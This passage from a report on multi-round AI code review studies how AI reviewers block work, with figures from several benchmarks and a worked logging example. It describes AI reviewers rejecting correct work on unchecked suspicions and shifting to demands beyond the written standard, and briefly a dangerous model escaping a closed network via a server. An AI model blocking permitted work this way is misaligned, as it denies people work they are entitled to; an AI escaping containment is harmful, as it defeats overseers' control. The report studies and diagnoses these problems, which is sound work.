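Farrag gives a good example from Claude Haiku, which rejected a function for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Haiku traced the function with 35 and 21 and found that it calls itself with 14 and 21 repeatedly, so it never finishes. Haiku then identified the faulty line and proposed a fix that returned the right answer, 7. A developer could check all of this in a minute or two.

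*Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code* (Cheng, 2026) describes a useful security report as one that explains where the problem is, how to trigger it and what the secure behaviour would be. A reviewer that can block work should also name the requirement the work breaks, because otherwise the principal can't tell whether the objection is a reason to block or only a suggestion.

Cheng had two models repair 26 known weaknesses across three versions of a web application. Cheng writes that when a report was vague, the repair tended to spread across files and interfaces, and later attempts went into undoing the side effects. This is Cheng's interpretation, as the study did not measure how far repairs spread after vague and precise reports. After each model had tried each weakness once, 36 of the 52 repairs had failed, and 32 of those had targeted the wrong location. Every report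 had included a repair plan, so a detailed objection can still send the author to the wrong part of the code. A second attempt, informed by the test results and sometimes by more of the code, reduced the failures to 12.

Cuadron and Gupta studied how well coding agents repair their work after an objection that gives no details. They gave the agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the last, and ran hidden tests after every request. When the work failed, they told the agent only that external verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the work. Five models repaired between 29% and 45% of their mistakes when the message arrived in the conversation where they had written the code. In a fresh conversation, where they had to work out from the files what they had done, they repaired roughly a tenth to a third.

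The bare message was still worth sending. In fresh conversations, it raised the average share of chains that ended with all tests passing from 51% to 59%. It also raised the share in which the agent broke something that had worked, by 3 to 9 percentage points depending on the model.

Naming the failing tests helped a great deal more:

| Fresh conversations | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
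| Mistakes repaired after one bare rejection | 16.8% | 12.6% |
| Mistakes repaired after up to four bare rejections | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| Mistakes repaired after one rejection naming the tests | 44.5% | 37.1% |
| Repair rounds that broke a working test, bare rejection | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| Repair rounds that broke a working test, tests named | 12.0% | 12.6% |

Cuadron and Gupta attribute the extra breakage in the last two rows to the agents changing more code when they knew which tests had failed. An author who receives a precise objection should therefore rerun the old tests as well as the new one.

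These results suggest that a long block can also happen when a reviewer is right but doesn't explain its objections. Two other models, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, received the bare rejection up to eight times in the same conversation, correctly each time, and more than 40% of their mistakes remained. To an impatient manager, a reviewer like this would look a lot like an obstructive one.

The researchers also rejected correct work at random. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra resubmitted it unchanged only about 1% of the time. They nearly always made a change that still passed the tests. An author's revision is therefore almost no evidence that the objection was true. These needless changes were riskier in fresh conversations, where 3.5% to 11.4% of them broke a passing test.

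### Giving the reviewer the test results

A reviewer that sees test results in advance might raise fewer false objections of the kind a test can settle. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, using patches that GPT-5.4 had written for real software issues. They call an objection *groundable* if an independent check available to the reviewer can settle it.

Six models first reviewed the patches with organised but unchecked notes on what had changed and what might be missing. They then reviewed the same patches with the results of the official tests. The comparison covers 122 patches, of which 32 were acceptable:

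| Reviewer | Defective patches rejected, notes only | With official results | Acceptable patches rejected, notes only | With official results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 70% | 98% | 75% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 (32B) | 69% | 96% | 66% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 (72B) | 43% | 91% | 44% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 51% | 100% | 41% | 0% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 28% | 90% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 100% | 62% | 0% |

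The official tests were also used to determine which patches counted as acceptable, so a reviewer that copied the test result would have scored 100%. Guo and colleagues present the figures as an upper bound because a company reviewing new work has no official tests to consult. The experiment still shows that most of these reviewers rejected a lot of good work because of suspicions they hadn't checked, and dropped those suspicions when they saw decisive evidence.

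On another set of patches, small models sometimes rejected correct work on the grounds that the official tests had failed, even though the evidence they were given showed a pass. Guo and colleagues recommend applying a clear test result automatically instead of having a small model reread it.

They also tried replacing the official tests with new ones written by a model. They kept a test only if it failed on the code before the patch, which showed that it was sensitive to the missing behaviour. About 74% of the patches in this set were defective. When a patch failed one of these tests, it was defective 82% of the time, so a failure was only modest evidence of a defect. When a patch passed, it was acceptable only 30% of the time, so a pass was almost no evidence that the patch was acceptable. Most cases got no decisive check and went to a weak reviewer, which produced 19 of the 21 false rejections.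 The reviewer was allowed to answer "uncertain" but did so in only 13 of 85 cases.

Telling a reviewer that the tests passed may not change its judgment. Farrag cites a study in which telling two AI judges that all the tests had passed had no significant effect on their judgments. A reviewer can reasonably remain suspicious, since a program can pass a handful of tests and fail elsewhere, but it should name the input on which it expects a failure.

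### Anthropic's verification step

Some products check objections before the author sees them. In Anthropic's Code Review, several agents look for different kinds of problems, and a separate step checks each finding against the code's actual behavior to remove false ones. According to Anthropic's documentation, each posted finding includes an explanation of why the system flagged the problem and how the system verified it.

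Teams can also adopt a stricter rule, such as the documentation's example that any claim about behaviour must cite a file and line in the source and not be inferred from a name. The product doesn't impose this rule by default. A citation makes an objection much quicker to check, but the objection can still be false. In round four, the reviewer could have cited the exact line that writes to the log and still overlooked the lock.

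*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, requires each reported issue to come with a test that demonstrates it. A finding without one becomes an informational note and can't have a high severity rating.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This doesn't show that 99% were correct, because an engineer who ignored a wrong finding may not have marked it. The announcement also doesn't give the share of findings that anyone rated. If engineers had rated one finding in ten, almost 10% of the rated findings could have been wrong. The company didn't report an independent check of the undisputed findings either. Since Code Review can't block a change by itself, its users also have less reason to dispute a finding than an author whose change is blocked. The figure also doesn't measure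 how many bugs the reviewer missed.

It is still mildly encouraging. If a large share of the findings had been obvious nonsense, one would expect more complaints from the engineers.

### When nobody can run a counterexample

Suppose a company plans to test a dangerous model in a closed network, and the reviewer objects that the model could escape through a badly configured server. Nobody should check this by letting the model try to escape. Other safety objections concern events too rare to wait for, or harms that would appear only after years of use.

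Requiring a working demonstration for every objection would be a mistake, because the reviewer would probably drop some real defects that are awkward to reproduce. The rule would also favour some kinds of defect over others. In the study by Paina and colleagues, 84% of the bugs that models reported needed only a particular input to trigger them, compared with 74% of the bugs that maintainers fixed. The bugs that maintainers fixed more often required a specific environment or a person looking at the output.

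The reviewer can often test an objection with a harmless substitute. In the network example, an engineer could run a simple program in place of the model and see whether the program can reach an outside address. If it can, the objection to the network is true, whatever the model would have done. For failures that take a long time to develop, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* mentions a test that moves a fake clock through failure and recovery.

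Where no substitute exists, the reviewer can break the predicted harm into steps and support each one separately. For example, a model can escape a closed network through a server only if the network allows connections to the server, the model can obtain a password for it, and the server can reach the internet. An engineer can check the first and third conditions in the configuration. If either is false, this route is closed. If both are true, the disagreement has narrowed from whether the plan is "safe" to whether the model could get the password.

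A documented incident in a similar system is also some support for an objection, because it shows that the failure is possible. But the reviewer should explain which features the two systems share, since almost any plan resembles some past incident if one describes both vaguely enough.

Many of these disputes are about who has the burden of proof. If the acceptance standard requires the author to show that the network is isolated, and the submission contains no test of this, then "the author has not shown isolation" is a true objection that anyone can verify by reading the submission. If the standard doesn't require this, the reviewer needs a reason to think the network is open. The principal should decide in writing who has the burden of proof before the review starts, because afterwards each side will have an interest in the answer.

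A frightening description of a harm is not evidence that the harm will happen, though it may justify spending more money on checking or waiting longer for the result. Agreement among several copies of the same model also adds little evidence.

Some objections will still be uncheckable after all this. The reviewer should then say what observation would show whether the objection is true, and who could make it. In the network example, that person might be the engineer who manages the passwords.

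## Sorting objections across rounds to detect a moving or unmeetable standard

To tell whether the reviewer has kept to one standard, the manager of the logging project has to compare each objection with what the reviewer accepted earlier. Checking every objection on its own through round seven may not be enough. The manager therefore needs a record of the earlier rounds and a copy of every version.

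### Keeping an objection record

An objection record has one row for each objection, however many times the reviewer repeats it. Each row gives the claim, the requirement behind it, the evidence, the round in which the reviewer first raised it and its current state. Zheng and colleagues use four states in MCR-Bench, their collection of multi-round code reviews. A defect is *new* in the round when someone first raises it, *open* while it remains unfixed, *resolved* once someone has verified the fix, and *reopened* if it comes back.

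These states describe real defects, so the record also needs a column for the result of checking the objection. Without one, "resolved" would cover both the crash problem, which the author had to fix, and the signatures, which the author added only to get past the reviewer. Here is the record for the logging case, assuming that the author fixed the error messages after round four:

| Objection | First raised | What happened next | Result of the check |
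|---|---|---|---|
| A crash loses entries | Round 1 | Open in round 2, resolved in round 3 | True |
| The temporary file contains access keys | Round 3 | Resolved in round 4 | True |
| Error messages contain access keys | Round 4 | Resolved in round 5 | True |
| Agents can overwrite each other's entries | Round 4 | Closed without a change | False |
| Entries have no digital signature | Round 5 | Resolved in round 6 | True but outside the standard |
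| There is no full-load test on live servers | Round 6 | Open | Not yet checkable |
| Entries might not survive every possible failure | Round 7 | New | True but outside the standard |

The reviewer never brought back an objection that the author had resolved, which counts in its favour. The objection it repeated in round two was about a defect that was still there.

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a reviewer that works from a similar record and can block changes to the internet company's code. When an engineer submits a new version, the reviewer receives its previous review and the state of each comment. It must repeat every unfixed finding and leave out the fixed ones. If an engineer has closed a comment, the reviewer leaves it closed unless the problem has become materially worse. A reply of "won't fix" also closes a finding. If the engineer replies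 "I disagree", the reviewer reads their reasons and either drops the finding or argues for it.

In the first month of Cloudflare's review system, the average change went through 2.7 reviews, and engineers used an emergency override on 0.6% of changes. This suggests that long blocks were uncommon, although the average could include a few very long ones. Cloudflare also deliberately biased the reviewer towards approval.

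The "won't fix" rule makes sense for human engineers who answer for their own code. At a safety gate, it would let an AI author close a valid objection by refusing to address it. The record should distinguish resolved objections from waived ones, and only the principal should be able to waive an objection. The record should also include the reason each objection was closed. GitHub (2026) added a field for this reason to its Copilot reviewer in August.

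The record of objections shouldn't depend on the reviewer's memory. GitHub warns that when Copilot reviews a change again, it may repeat comments that users have already resolved or marked as unhelpful. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) deliberately had an AI reviewer assess successive drafts of scientific papers without seeing earlier drafts, reviews or scores, so that old judgments would not bias new ones. That worry is reasonable, since an alarming earlier verdict can make a model more likely to reject. But a reviewer with no memory can't notice when it contradicts its earlier reviews. A sensible compromise is to have the reviewer read the new version without the history, and then have someone else match its objections to the record.

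### Sending an earlier version back for review

A late objection is one that the reviewer first raises after round one. If the objection is true, the manager can classify it in three steps:

1. Look for the requirement in the acceptance standard as it stood before round one. If it isn't there, the standard has changed.
2. If it is there, run the test for the objection on the round-one version. If that version fails, the defect was there from the start and the reviewer missed it.
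3. If the round-one version passes, or lacks the part in question, run the test on each later version in turn. The revision that produced the first failure introduced the defect.

Running the test on the system that was live before the change also helps. If the old system has the same defect, blocking the change doesn't protect anyone from it. Anthropic's Code Review gives bugs that existed before a change their own label, and Cloudflare tells its security reviewer to ignore problems in unchanged code that the change doesn't affect.

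When no test exists for an objection, the reviewer has to look at the old version again. It should do this in a fresh session, without being told about the late objection, because otherwise it may just agree with it. It should also make more than one pass. A reply in *Bugbot should resolve outdated comments*, a forum thread about the AI reviewer in the code editor Cursor, explains that a second run may not find the same bug because language models are probabilistic.

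If the reviewer raises the objection in only some passes over the old version, it probably missed the problem by chance in round one. If it raises the objection every time, something about the reviewer has probably changed since then, such as its model, its instructions or the files it reads. If it never raises it, the objection may depend on something in the newer version, or on the reviewer having read the history of the dispute.

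In the logging case, the first late objection, in round three, is that a temporary file exposes keys. The round-one version has no temporary file, so the author's second fix introduced the problem. The manager can test one of the round-four objections by passing an error message containing a key through the round-one version. The key appears in the log, so the reviewer missed this defect in three earlier rounds. The other round-four objection is false, so it doesn't need classifying, but it still counts against the reviewer's precision.

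The written standard doesn't mention signatures, and neither the old system nor the round-one version had them. The reviewer didn't object to their absence in the first four rounds, but did in round five. The reviewer has therefore changed its standard, whether or not signatures are a good idea.

Round six is harder to classify because the standard requires entries to survive a crash but doesn't say what evidence the author must provide. The reviewer may be asking for stronger proof than before, and the manager has to decide whether the standard calls for it. The demand in round seven goes beyond the standard, and every version fails it, including the system the company was using before the change.

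Of the six late objections, one was about a defect that a fix had introduced, one was about a defect the reviewer had missed, one was false, and three were new demands. The two about real defects both came by round four. The reviewer was therefore mostly rigorous for four rounds and then began to move its standard. The manager would not have learned this from the author's complaint or the reviewer's defence.

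### How many late objections should worry the principal

A late objection doesn't prove bad faith, since even the best model Zheng and colleagues tested missed more than a third of the known defects. If a reviewer had an independent 63% chance of noticing each defect in each round, it would miss 14% of the original defects in both of the first two rounds (0.37² ≈ 0.14). At 34%, the weakest model's rate, it would miss 44%. Since models tend to repeat their mistakes, a real reviewer would probably raise fewer of these defects late and miss more of them entirely.

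There is no established threshold for how many late objections are too many, so what follows is only a rough guide.

Late discoveries of old defects are better evidence of how thorough the reviewer is than of its motives. Even if they make up half of the late objections, the reviewer isn't being obstructive. But if the reviewer is still finding old defects in round four or five, it has probably missed others, and a second reviewer should read the whole work.

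Defects introduced by fixes are mostly the author's responsibility, and are best measured against the number of revisions. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, roughly 5% to 13% of repair rounds in fresh conversations broke a working test. If one revision in three breaks something, the author should test its fixes better before resubmitting.

False objections are common even from reviewers with no reason to obstruct. In MCR-Bench, 37% to 54% of the models' comments did not match a known defect. Some of these may have been right, because the known defects are only those that human reviewers had raised. A reviewer that is wrong a third of the time is therefore not unusual, though the principal may still decide it is too unreliable to have the power to block.

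Almost none of a reviewer's objections should change the standard. A defect can be hard to see, but a reviewer can easily check whether a requirement is in a short written standard. One objection that changes the standard is a reason to ask where the requirement came from. Two in consecutive rounds are a reason to pause revisions until the principal has ruled on them.

A block that lasts seven rounds may produce only five or ten late objections, so one misclassified objection can change the percentages a lot. With a sample this small, reading the objections is more useful than calculating percentages.

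### How well models keep track of earlier rounds

MCR-Bench is the most direct evidence on whether a model can keep a record of objections itself. Zheng and colleagues built it from changes to open-source projects that maintainers had eventually accepted. A language model extracted the defects that human reviewers had raised and tracked each one through the rounds of review. The researchers ran this process three times, kept only the reviews on which all three runs agreed, and had experienced developers check them. The resulting 2,269 reviews average 2.4 defects each.

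They then gave seven models the code changes for each round along with the discussion so far. All seven models date from the second half of 2025, so they are about a year old, and current models may well do better. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine precision and the share of defects found into one number between 0 and 1:

| Model | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 6 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
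| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that most models get worse as the rounds go on. The best ones did, but GLM-4.7 stayed about level, and the two weakest started with scores too low to fall much. Reviews that last eight rounds are likely to involve harder code than reviews that end after two, which could explain part of the decline. The figures for the last rounds are also noisy, since 85% of the reviews took three to five rounds. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 0.62 in round seven, higher than in round two.

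The models also had trouble tracking a defect's state, which was in effect whether it was new, open, resolved or reopened. For defects they had correctly identified, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the right state 80% of the time and GPT-5.2 71%, while Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Max were right less than half the time.

In about three fifths of the state errors, a model reported an old defect as new. The defect had already been resolved in 38.29% of the state errors and was still open in 22.06%. Another 18.20% were resolved defects reported as open, and 16.01% were open defects reported as resolved.

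The 38.29% is a share of the errors, not of all the defects. If each model made the same mix of errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 would have reported a resolved defect as new for about 8% of the defects it identified, and Qwen3 Max for about 21%. An author could easily take this for a refusal to accept any fix.

Four programmers also sorted the models' mistakes by cause. In 32.5% of the false alarms, the model confused versions of the code and so overlooked a fix. In 27.8%, it treated a suggestion or a speculative worry as a defect, which the researchers call over-reviewing. In 22.4%, it didn't know the project's conventions, and in 12.1% it ignored which versions of a language or other software the code had to support. The remaining 5.2% had other causes.

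The largest of these causes is easy to catch, because someone can run the old test on the new version. Over-reviewing is harder to catch, because a speculative worry may have no test. It also looks the most like a moving standard, because the model can raise a different objection every round.

The record can also help catch missed defects. In 25.1% of misses, the model had stopped mentioning a defect that remained unfixed. In another 15.2% it mistook a partial fix for a complete one, and in 6.5% it believed the developer's assurances without checking the code enough. An objection that disappears from the reviewer's list may still be unresolved, so the record should keep it open until someone has verified the fix.

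Zheng and colleagues adapted two existing review tools to multi-round reviews, and both generally did worse than the same models with a direct prompt. The tools were designed for a single review, so this is not a fair test of a system like Cloudflare's.

### Holding the standard still

The most obvious protection against a moving standard is to write the standard down before round one. Cloudflare has written rules for which findings lead to approval and which block a change. For example, a single warning in otherwise clean code doesn't block the change. The rules also list what reviewers should not flag, such as theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. A similar rule in the logging company's standard would have excluded objections based on the destruction of every disk.

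However, a fixed standard can be wrong. If the manager learns in round five that someone has been altering old log entries, requiring signatures becomes sensible, but a reviewer that kept strictly to the original standard would approve a change without them.

*A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (Chen and Cheng, 2026) describes a way to change the standard openly. The coding model works against an explicit list of acceptance checks, and a person must approve any change to them. When a defect escapes the checks, the team must extend the list, correct it or make an explicit ruling. The evidence comes from Chen and Cheng building their own project-management system, so it shows that the method is workable but not that it beats the alternatives.

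In the logging case, the manager could add signatures to the standard, note the date and reason, and say whether the current change has to wait for them. This causes some delay while the manager decides, but the author then knows that the requirement came from the manager, and it applies to everyone else's changes too.

The principal can also freeze the context, meaning the model, instructions and reference documents that the reviewer uses. Vats and colleagues did something similar for scientific papers, letting their reviewer search only for work that had appeared at least three months before a paper's submission date. Without this limit, the reviewer criticised papers for not citing research that didn't exist when they were written.

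The reviewer must see the latest code in each round, or it will keep reporting defects that the author has fixed. The code should stay the same only during a round. Under the procedure in *Adversarial Review*, the author may not edit the work while the reviewer and its critic are still settling their objections. After an edit, the work needs a fresh review, because approval of one version doesn't carry over to the next.

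Freezing the documents can cause a reviewer to miss later developments. Between rounds two and six, for example, a security researcher might publish a flaw in the library that writes the log files, and a reviewer with the old documents would not know about it. One remedy is a final check with up-to-date information just before release. Any new finding should go to the principal, who can decide whether it justifies reopening the review.

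A third approach is to limit later rounds to serious findings. Anthropic suggests telling its reviewer to post only important findings after the first review. The company says this prevents a one-line fix from "reaching round seven on style alone". The rule could remove many objections. In MCR-Bench, only 23% of the defects that human reviewers raised were major or worse, and about two thirds concerned readability, structure, documentation or tests rather than how the software behaves.

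This rule is risky because a reviewer may underestimate a real defect. If the reviewer had labelled the keys in error messages as minor in round four, the rule would have hidden them, even though the standard forbids any access key in the log. A safer version would treat any breach of a written condition as serious, whatever label the reviewer gives it. Minor defects that appear late would still go into the record, and the author could fix them after release.

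Who applies the rule also matters. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, the model may take an instruction such as "only report high-severity issues" literally and report less. Anthropic recommends asking for every issue and filtering the results in a separate step, which also lets the principal see what the filter removed.

### When someone replaces the reviewer's model

A written standard can stay the same while the reviewer's interpretation of it changes. *Observations From Building a PR Review Loop* (joshtronic, August 2026) describes a home-made system in which one AI agent writes code and another reviews it. After joshtronic changed some of the system's models from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5, the approval rate dropped by about half.

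The new model may have approved less work because it was finding more real defects. Anthropic says that Opus 5 finds bugs at a high rate and that its additional findings are "mostly real issues". If so, the old model had been approving defective work, and the lower approval rate was an improvement.

CodeRabbit's *Claude Opus 5 review* (2026) suggests a less flattering explanation. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, tested the model on about 100 known problems from open-source projects. At the highest effort setting tested, Opus 5 caught 55.2% of them, while the mix of models CodeRabbit already used caught 61.1%. Opus 5 also made about four times as many minor comments, and a smaller share of all its comments identified a known problem (28.6% against 32.8%). CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in making its own mix look good, and the comparison was not with Opus 4.8 alone. Still, a reviewer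 that raises many more minor points would probably approve less often if the gate treated them as reasons to reject.

We can't tell from joshtronic's account which explanation is right. It doesn't include the number of reviews or how many of the new objections were true. It also doesn't specify which models changed, so the agent that wrote the code may have changed too. The system was also having trouble with unusually large changes around the same time.

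The reviewer also couldn't open the surrounding files. For security reasons, it saw only the text of the change, so it raised every problem it couldn't rule out. The author would then try to satisfy objections that were wrong or that it had already dealt with, and large changes kept going back through review until joshtronic stepped in.

The remedy was to tell the author what the reviewer could see. The author could then fix an objection, escalate it or dismiss it with evidence, but failing to confirm an objection did not count as evidence against it. Approvals became more likely again with Opus 5 still in place, so at least some of the rejections seem to have come from missing information that the author could supply.

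Different models may also review two rounds of the same change. If one of Cloudflare's models is overloaded, the system automatically switches to an older one from the same family, and staff can reassign models while the system is running. Both are sensible ways to keep reviews going during an outage.

The objection record should include the exact model and instructions used in every round. If either changes during a block, the manager can give the previous version of the code to both the old reviewer and the new one. If the new reviewer objects to code that the old one accepted, the cause is the change of reviewer rather than anything the author did. Some of these objections may still be valid, and the author should fix any that identify a breach of the standard. For the rest, the fairest approach is to finish the review with the old reviewer and use the new one from the next code change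 onwards.

### Papers that stayed rejected after every revision

Some work fails no matter how often the author revises it. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLM-REVAL* by simulating the review process of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. AI reviewers scored 100 papers by human authors out of ten and accepted those that scored at least six. An AI agent then revised the rejected papers in response to the reviews and resubmitted them, for up to six rounds in all.

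Revision usually helped. In the 2025 version of the study, the average score of the rejected human papers rose from 5.66 to 6.02 after one revision. But 5% of the human papers were still rejected after five revisions, while every paper written by an AI agent passed by round three. Papers on risks, fairness and other limitations of AI did especially badly. Human papers on such topics again scored persistently low in a later version of the study, which used GPT-5.5 as the main reviewer.

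Li and colleagues attribute these rejections to reviewer bias. They found that human-written papers with more negative words in their abstracts tended to score lower. Having a language model polish 40% of the text of human-written papers raised their average score from 5.69 to 5.94, although the polishing was supposed to leave the content unchanged. If wording can decide whether a paper passes, a paper may be rejected even after its defects are fixed.

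The evidence that the rejected papers were good is weaker. In the 2025 version, human reviewers gave them about five out of ten, and ICLR accepted one of them. A paper with a negative abstract can also deserve rejection. The possible bias against negative language still matters for safety reviews, because an honest safety plan has to describe what could go wrong. A reviewer with this bias might reward an author for leaving out a risk.

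Revision can also fail because the author can't do what the reviewer asks. Li and colleagues had people examine 230 objections to the AI agent's papers. They set aside 56, about a quarter, because no change to the text could have resolved them. The revisions improved the papers on 81 of the other 174 objections.

An objection that survives every revision can also be right. Vats and colleagues had an AI agent revise 30 papers, including 25 that ICLR had rejected and five it considered borderline. The agent could rewrite the text, change the code and run new experiments. It resolved 128 of 150 objections to how the authors did the research, but only two of 18 objections to the idea itself, such as that it wasn't new.

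The final reviews still contained objections to the papers' ideas, and the researchers checked these objections next. Fourteen of them cited specific earlier work. All 23 cited papers existed, and the researchers judged that they supported the objections. The agent's instructions barred it from changing a paper's central contribution, so no permitted revision could have answered these objections.

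The logging change could have had the same problem. If the reviewer had shown that no system that saves entries in batches can meet the crash requirement, no revision that kept batches could have succeeded. The company could still have met the standard by giving up batches, because the old system, which saved each entry immediately, already met it.

Asking the reviewer to describe something that would pass helps show whether the design or the demand is at fault. If it can describe a different design that meets the written standard, the author may need to start again. In round seven, the reviewer demanded a log that would survive the loss of every disk holding it. No log can do that, so the demand was at fault.

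## Judging whether the rounds are converging

Sorting the late objections shows whether the reviewer has kept to one standard, but not whether another round is likely to help. That depends on whether the rounds are converging. If they are, the number of verified serious defects falls towards zero, and the fixes add few new ones.

The total number of objections is a poor measure of whether the rounds are converging. In the logging case, the reviewer raised 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 1 objections over the seven rounds, but the number of verified breaches of the written standard was 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The work had improved a lot by round five, although the full-load test, which nobody has run, could still reveal a defect.

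### A simple model of repeated review

Suppose a version of the work contains R serious defects. The reviewer finds a share p of them, the author fixes every defect the reviewer finds, and each fix adds a new defects on average. The next version then contains

R_next = R − pR + apR = R × (1 − p(1 − a)).

The number of defects falls as long as a, the number of new defects the author adds per fix, is below 1. This is easy to achieve, and most authors do, so it is more practical to ask how fast the number falls.

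Suppose a change starts with ten serious defects, and its author adds one new defect for every ten fixes. If the reviewer finds 63% of the defects in each round, as the best model did in Zheng and colleagues' tests, fewer than one defect remains after three revisions. At 34%, the worst model's rate, this takes seven revisions. A mediocre reviewer can therefore block an honest author's change for seven rounds without changing its standard or inventing defects. Fixes that don't work slow this down further, because they have the same effect as a lower detection rate.

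The model is too optimistic in at least two ways. Reviewers find the easy defects first, so p tends to fall as the rounds go on, and the reviewer may run out of objections while the hard defects are still there. Authors also act on false objections, and those edits can add defects too. If the reviewer raises f false objections in every round and the author changes the code each time, the number of defects stops falling at

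af / (p(1 − a)).

With p at 50%, a at 0.1 and two false objections per round, this would come to an average of 0.44 serious defects in the work, however long the review went on.

### How false alarms alone can sustain a block

Many reviewers consist of separate checks, any one of which can block the work. Suppose there are 30 independent checks, each with a false alarm rate of 5%. Correct work passes all of them with probability 0.95³⁰, or 21%, so the reviewer rejects correct work 79% of the time. If the checks' errors are also independent from round to round, the reviewer rejects the same correct work five times in a row with probability 0.79⁵, or about 30%.

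A reviewer that makes a single judgment with a false alarm rate of 6% would do this less than once in a million. To someone looking at one check at a time, the 30-check gate seems slightly more accurate than this reviewer. For the whole gate to have a false alarm rate of 5%, each of the 30 checks would need a rate of about 0.17%.

The 30 checks also produce an average of 1.5 false objections per round on correct work, and this average doesn't fall as the work improves. The table adds these false objections to the model above, with ten initial defects, p = 50%, a = 0.2, and an author who doesn't change the code in response to them.

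| Round | Defects in the work | True objections | False objections | All objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

When a noisy reviewer looks at nearly finished work, the number of objections should fall quickly and then level off above zero. By round seven, almost nine in ten of the objections are false. But a slow trickle of real defects would produce much the same totals, so someone still has to check the objections.

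These figures assume that errors are independent, which they usually aren't. Correlation between the checks makes the gate less likely to reject correct work. In the extreme case, all 30 checks err on the same submissions, and the gate rejects only 5% of correct work. Correlation between rounds, however, makes a false block last longer. If the reviewer with the 6% rate repeated its errors, it would reject the same 6% of correct work in every round.

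Real reviewers mostly repeat their verdicts. When Farrag resampled rejections, about five in six stood. If every further rejection were equally likely to stand, a reviewer with a 6% false alarm rate would reject the same correct work five times running about 3% of the time. That is uncommon, but tens of thousands of times more likely than if the reviewer's errors were independent. The 3% is probably too high, because some of Farrag's programs were defective.

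The objection record also helps distinguish the two kinds of error, because independent false alarms tend to concern something new each time, while a repeated error keeps producing the same objection.

### Two long audits that reached zero

Calboreanu (2026), in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, reports a review in which the ninth round was the first to find no defects. The review covered eight documents, about 7,150 lines in all, containing instructions for seven AI agents that process a company's work tickets. Claude models checked the documents for contradictions and found 51 defects over about five weeks. Someone fixed the defects between rounds.

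| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All defects found | 15 | 8 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| High-severity defects found | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Documents read together | 1 | 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Calboreanu applied the Mann–Kendall test, which compares every pair of rounds to check whether later rounds tend to have lower counts. The count was lower in the later round in 30 of the 36 pairs, higher in four and equal in two. If the counts were in random order, a trend this strong in either direction would occur less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008).

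The trend is real, but its cause is hard to determine. The reviewer read more documents together as the audit went on (bottom row), so it could find kinds of defects it couldn't have found earlier. This could explain the jumps in rounds three and five. Fixes also created new defects. For example, removing a setting in round five made an entry in the change history wrong, which the reviewer caught in round six. Calboreanu ran each round only once, so some of the ups and downs may be chance.

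The row for high-severity defects is more worrying than the total. All five appeared between rounds four and eight, while the total was falling. In round eight, the reviewer found that one agent stored a ticket's priority under one name and the next agent looked for it under another, which could have broken ticket sorting without an error message. A manager who stopped after round six, when the total had dropped from 15 to 1, would have left three of the five serious defects in place.

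A larger case looks even less like a smooth decline. Abenhaïm (2026), in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, had an agent change 189 files of a program with more than 700,000 lines, without any human review of the code. New sessions of the same agent then compared the code with a written specification and corrected whatever didn't match. Over 17 cycles they made 116 corrections:

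10, 12, 9, 21, 2, 7, 8, 13, 6, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 10, 0, 0.

The count stayed at three or four for five cycles, rose to ten, then dropped straight to zero. The five steady cycles might have suggested a constant background of trivial findings. The agent had earlier checked the specification itself over 14 cycles, and the number of corrections showed no decline before it fell from eight in cycle 13 to zero in cycle 14.

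Abenhaïm found no bugs when first running the program or in about thirty later sessions. This is encouraging, but Abenhaïm's company sells the agent, and nobody independently checked how many of the 116 corrections were necessary. In both audits, the model that judged the work clean also came from the same family as the model that wrote it. Still, both cases suggest that a reviewer can keep finding problems for a long time and then stop, while a reviewer that invents a fault every time would never stop.

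### Revisions that lose correct work

In the model so far, each revision is mostly an improvement. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, tested what happens when an author has to keep revising. They made a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, revise each of 30 faulty Python functions three times, whether or not the code was already correct. In one version of the experiment, the language model saw up-to-date test results before every revision. It made five attempts at each function, 150 in all.

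| | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version correct | 82.0% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| Some version so far correct | 82.0% | 84.7% | 85.3% |

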